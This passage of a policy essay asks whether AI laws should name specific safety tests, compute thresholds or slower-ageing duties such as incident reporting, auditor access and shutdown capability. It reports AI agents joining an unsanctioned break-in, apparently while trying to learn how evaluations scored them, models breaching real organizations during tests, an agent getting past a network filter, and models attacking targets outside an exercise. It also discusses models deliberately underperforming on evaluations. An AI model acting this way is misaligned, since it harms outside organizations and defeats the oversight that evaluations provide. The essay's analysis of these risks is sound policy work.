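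*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how such tests work. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design simpler stand-in tasks for each, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer holds back the release or adds protection. If it fails, people conclude that it is safe. That conclusion assumes that the evaluators thought of every serious harm, that a model that fails a stand-in task would also fail to cause the real harm, and that the tests drew out the model's best performance.

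Barnett and Thiergart, who work at MIRI, think evaluators may be able to justify these assumptions when the danger is a person misusing the model. For example, evaluators can get a version without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. But they don't yet see how to justify the assumptions for a model that acts on its own, because it might deliberately underperform on evaluations or cause harm in a way no human had considered.

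Reports in the summer of 2026 showed that some tests were themselves dangerous. METR reported in August that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board before and during the Hugging Face break-in, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the evaluation scored them. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. One model had produced a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

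Anthropic temporarily halted external cyber evaluations, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which it published on August 31. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after another agent got past a network filter in September.

Under the imagined statute, Anthropic could have continued the tests despite the risk to other organizations, broken the law by releasing a model without them, or released nothing. Withholding a more powerful model might be right if nobody can test it safely. But the statute covers every release, so it would also have delayed a minor update that made an existing model harder to misuse.

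A waiver would have solved this, because the problem was temporary. An agency with power over the test conditions could also have solved it, by telling evaluators to simulate the whole network instead of connecting models to real systems. NHTSA used this kind of power to allow a gentler airbag test.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in full simulation, with OpenAI's filters against hacking requests switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model attacked targets outside the exercise without being asked, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, The Next Web reported in September. Because the targets were simulated, the institute discovered a serious danger without harming anyone. Testing with safeguards off still made sense, but evaluators needed to change where and how they did it.

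Testing capacity could also be a problem if the statute required an outside tester. An evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, and in 2026 it listed three recent models that it had not yet published time horizons for. METR chooses which models to measure and has limited staff, so a well-funded government tester could do more. But if the law required a test before every release, a shortage of testers could delay every developer.

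Barnett and Thiergart would instead require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. Outside experts would review the justifications, and development would stop if these were inadequate. Because the rule names no test, it would survive the replacement of any particular one. However, Barnett and Thiergart also think that developers cannot currently justify many of the assumptions, so enforcing the rule strictly today would stop some development. Lawmakers who support a halt might welcome that, but others could vote for what looks like a transparency rule without realizing how strict it is.

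### An imagined law that relied on one compute figure

A 2024 statute could instead have applied only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. If Congress had set that threshold between the amounts used for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, the law would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, the stronger model.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that such thresholds can miss a small model that spreads misinformation and cover a harmless climate model. They also warn that firms will change their technology to escape the rule. Their example is the European Union's law on genetically modified crops, which covered plants altered with recombinant DNA, a way of splicing in chosen genes. Seed producers turned to radiation and chemicals that cause random mutations, methods the law treated differently. The resulting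 crops may be at least as risky as the ones the law covered.

AI developers could do something similar. If the law counted only the initial training run, they could use more computation for later training or let a model reason for longer when it answers. They could also train a small model on a large model's answers, which can give it much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computation.

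A compute figure has some advantages over a test score, though. Developers know roughly how much computation they will use before they start training, so a law can apply before a dangerous model exists. Officials can check the figure against chip and electricity records, and no model can deliberately underperform on it. Wang and colleagues accept technical thresholds when three conditions hold: a technology-neutral rule would be impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the harms.

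A threshold in a law about catastrophic risks might well meet these conditions. Wang and colleagues generally prefer to regulate how people use AI, but that is difficult when the danger is a model escaping its developer's control, which could happen before anyone uses the model. The argument for a threshold is weaker in a law about bias in hiring, where regulators can examine the hiring system directly.

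Of the three imagined laws, the one with the compute threshold would probably have held up best, because the most powerful models still tend to need a great deal of computation. It would have become less accurate over time but would not have stopped working all at once. The errors would accumulate if no one could update the law. An agency that could raise or lower the threshold, and extend the law to dangerous models below it, could correct most of them.

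### The argument from Yucca Mountain

These imagined laws suggest that some AI mandates would be fragile. Someone might make the stronger claim that the history of Yucca Mountain predicts this. The argument has four premises:

1. When a legislature names a solution that nobody has fully tested, evidence or opposition will probably count against it later.
2. The legislature will then be slow to change the law.
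3. In the meantime, officials will adjust the rules they control to suit the named solution, and nobody will develop the alternatives.
4. AI safety methods are less well tested than deep burial was in 1987, and they change faster.

Therefore a law that names one AI safety method would be at least as fragile as the 1987 law.

The first premise is plausible for AI, but Yucca Mountain is a poor precedent for it, because a lack of acceptance probably did more than evidence to end that project. An AI test needs no site, so no community has to live next to it and no state official can refuse it water. Foreign developers might still refuse to give American testers access to their models, much as foreign ports resisted scanning containers. But the main danger to an AI test is evidence that it doesn't work, so the oxygen rule for petrol is a closer parallel.

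The second premise partly depends on how much money people have already spent. DOE spent billions of dollars on Yucca Mountain, whereas running one model through Epoch's unsolved mathematics problems cost roughly $20,000. Writing a good test costs more, especially if experts have to invent the problems, but hardly anyone would defend a useless test just because it had been expensive.

Companies whose models already pass a bad test would prefer to keep it, and so would testers who earn fees from it. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, point out that AI developers also play a leading part in designing and promoting evaluations, so a company could end up defending its own test. Supporters of an AI law might also keep a bad test for fear that reopening the law would weaken the rest of it, as EPIC said had happened in Colorado.

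Several governments are also making AI laws at once, which should make any single mistake less serious. If Congress required a poor test, developers that sell in Europe would still have to meet the EU's requirement for state-of-the-art evaluation, and American officials could see whether the tests used there worked better. Other countries' progress on nuclear waste did not help DOE much because DOE could not bury American waste in Finland, but anyone can copy a better test. This protection would shrink if Congress barred the states from writing their own rules, or if governments copied one another's mistakes, as several did with Utah's digital signature law.

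The third premise combines two claims that don't apply equally to AI. The claim about adjusting the rules applies strongly. Federal agencies needed years of formal rulemaking to change the tests for Yucca Mountain, but an official could change the result of an AI test in an afternoon by choosing another harness or budget. Abdu and Jacobs warn that numerical scores look objective, which hides the choices behind them. If a popular model were about to fail a legal test, officials would have a strong incentive to find fault with the test.

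The claim that a mandate shuts out alternatives is much weaker for AI. The 1987 law stopped work at every other site, but a law requiring one AI test would leave researchers free to develop others unless it also had an exclusivity clause. Epoch and ARC Prize did not need government permission to create their tests. The mandated test might still take money and staff away from better ones, because companies would have to run it first.

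The fourth premise is true, but it leaves out a benefit of requiring tests. If every developer must run an AI test, each release produces a new result, and those results are also evidence about the test itself. OpenAI began to suspect that models had seen the answers to SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. If developers had to publish such results, legislators could learn within months that a test was failing. This helps only if someone can then change the law, and the results don't measure dangers that the test leaves out.

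Yucca Mountain therefore does not show that an AI mandate would be as fragile as the 1987 law. An AI mandate would probably be less vulnerable to local opposition and sunk costs, but more vulnerable to new evidence. AI tests become outdated quickly, which is a better reason than the nuclear history for keeping a named test out of a statute.

### Which duties would age slowly?

Some duties depend much less on the current technology. A law that requires developers to report serious incidents specifies what to disclose and to whom, which stays useful whatever kind of model causes the incident. According to OpenAI's August technical report, Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in on July 16, four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. A good reporting law would therefore cover victims as well as developers, and neither duty would depend on a particular test.

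A requirement to give auditors access to models should last too, since auditors can bring new tests. The kind of access they need will change, though, so a statute that listed only chat access would soon be too narrow. A chat window might be enough to see whether a model gives dangerous advice, but an auditor who studies agents also needs their tools, their logs and sometimes a version without safeguards.

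A law requiring developers to be able to shut down their models should stay useful as long as the models run on computers the developers control. It would do little about a model whose weights had been published, because nobody can switch off every downloaded copy. Shutdowns will also become more disruptive as hospitals and businesses rely more on AI, so governments may become less willing to order them even though developers can still carry them out.

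Requirements to use a particular training technique would probably become outdated much faster. In 2024 many developers still relied heavily on training that rewarded the answers human raters preferred. A statute that required human ratings would have discouraged developers from using AI systems to do more of the rating. It would also have become less useful as models began to write code and proofs that few raters could check.

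| Duty | How it would probably age | What could make it outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | Slowly | A definition that omits new kinds of accident |
| Give auditors access | Slowly | A fixed list of what they may see |
| Be able to shut a model down | Slowly | Copies on computers the developer doesn't control |
| Meet duties above one compute figure | Over several years | Models that gain ability from less training |
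| Use a named training technique | Over a few years | Models that outgrow the technique |
| Run a named test | Within months or a couple of years | Leaked answers, saturation or unsafe conditions |
| Reach a named score | At least as fast as the test | A change in the harness, budget or problems |

Even the duties that age slowly need details that could become outdated, such as the definition of an incident. A company could also report every accident, admit every auditor and keep a working off switch, and still release a dangerous model. To prevent that, someone has to judge from tests whether a model is safe enough.

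### Would waiting mean no law at all?

Supporters of naming a method in law could reply that AI science may not settle for decades. Tobacco companies used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation for years, and AI companies could do the same. Congress may also have the votes to act for only a short time, perhaps after a disaster. If lawmakers insist on a method that will last, they could miss that chance and leave the public unprotected, when a flawed test might have caught at least some dangerous models.

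The model of naming a method supports part of this reply. Suppose the flexible rule would barely work (*f* = 0.2) because developers could define safety however they liked. If an outdated test were useless but harmless (*c* = 0), naming a test that worked for 18 months would be worthwhile as long as Congress replaced it within six years of the test becoming outdated. If relying on the outdated test caused a yearly loss of 0.5, Congress would have about 21 months to replace it, and at a loss of 1 it would have a year.

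The strength of the reply depends largely on how much harm an outdated test does. The test could be nearly harmless if officials treated it as one piece of evidence and could still restrict a model that passed. But if passing gave a company legal permission to release a model, the harm could be great, because the law would protect the company even after everyone knew the test had stopped working. Barnett and Thiergart make the related argument that developers should run evaluations even when they can't justify the assumptions behind them, but should not then use the results to argue that a model is safe.

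Lawmakers can pass a law now without making any test permanent. They could enact the duties that age slowly and let an agency choose the tests, or name a first test in the statute and let the agency replace it. Either approach would still have the usual drawbacks of delegated power, such as delays and reversals after elections, but Congress would not need another brief period of agreement each time a benchmark became outdated.
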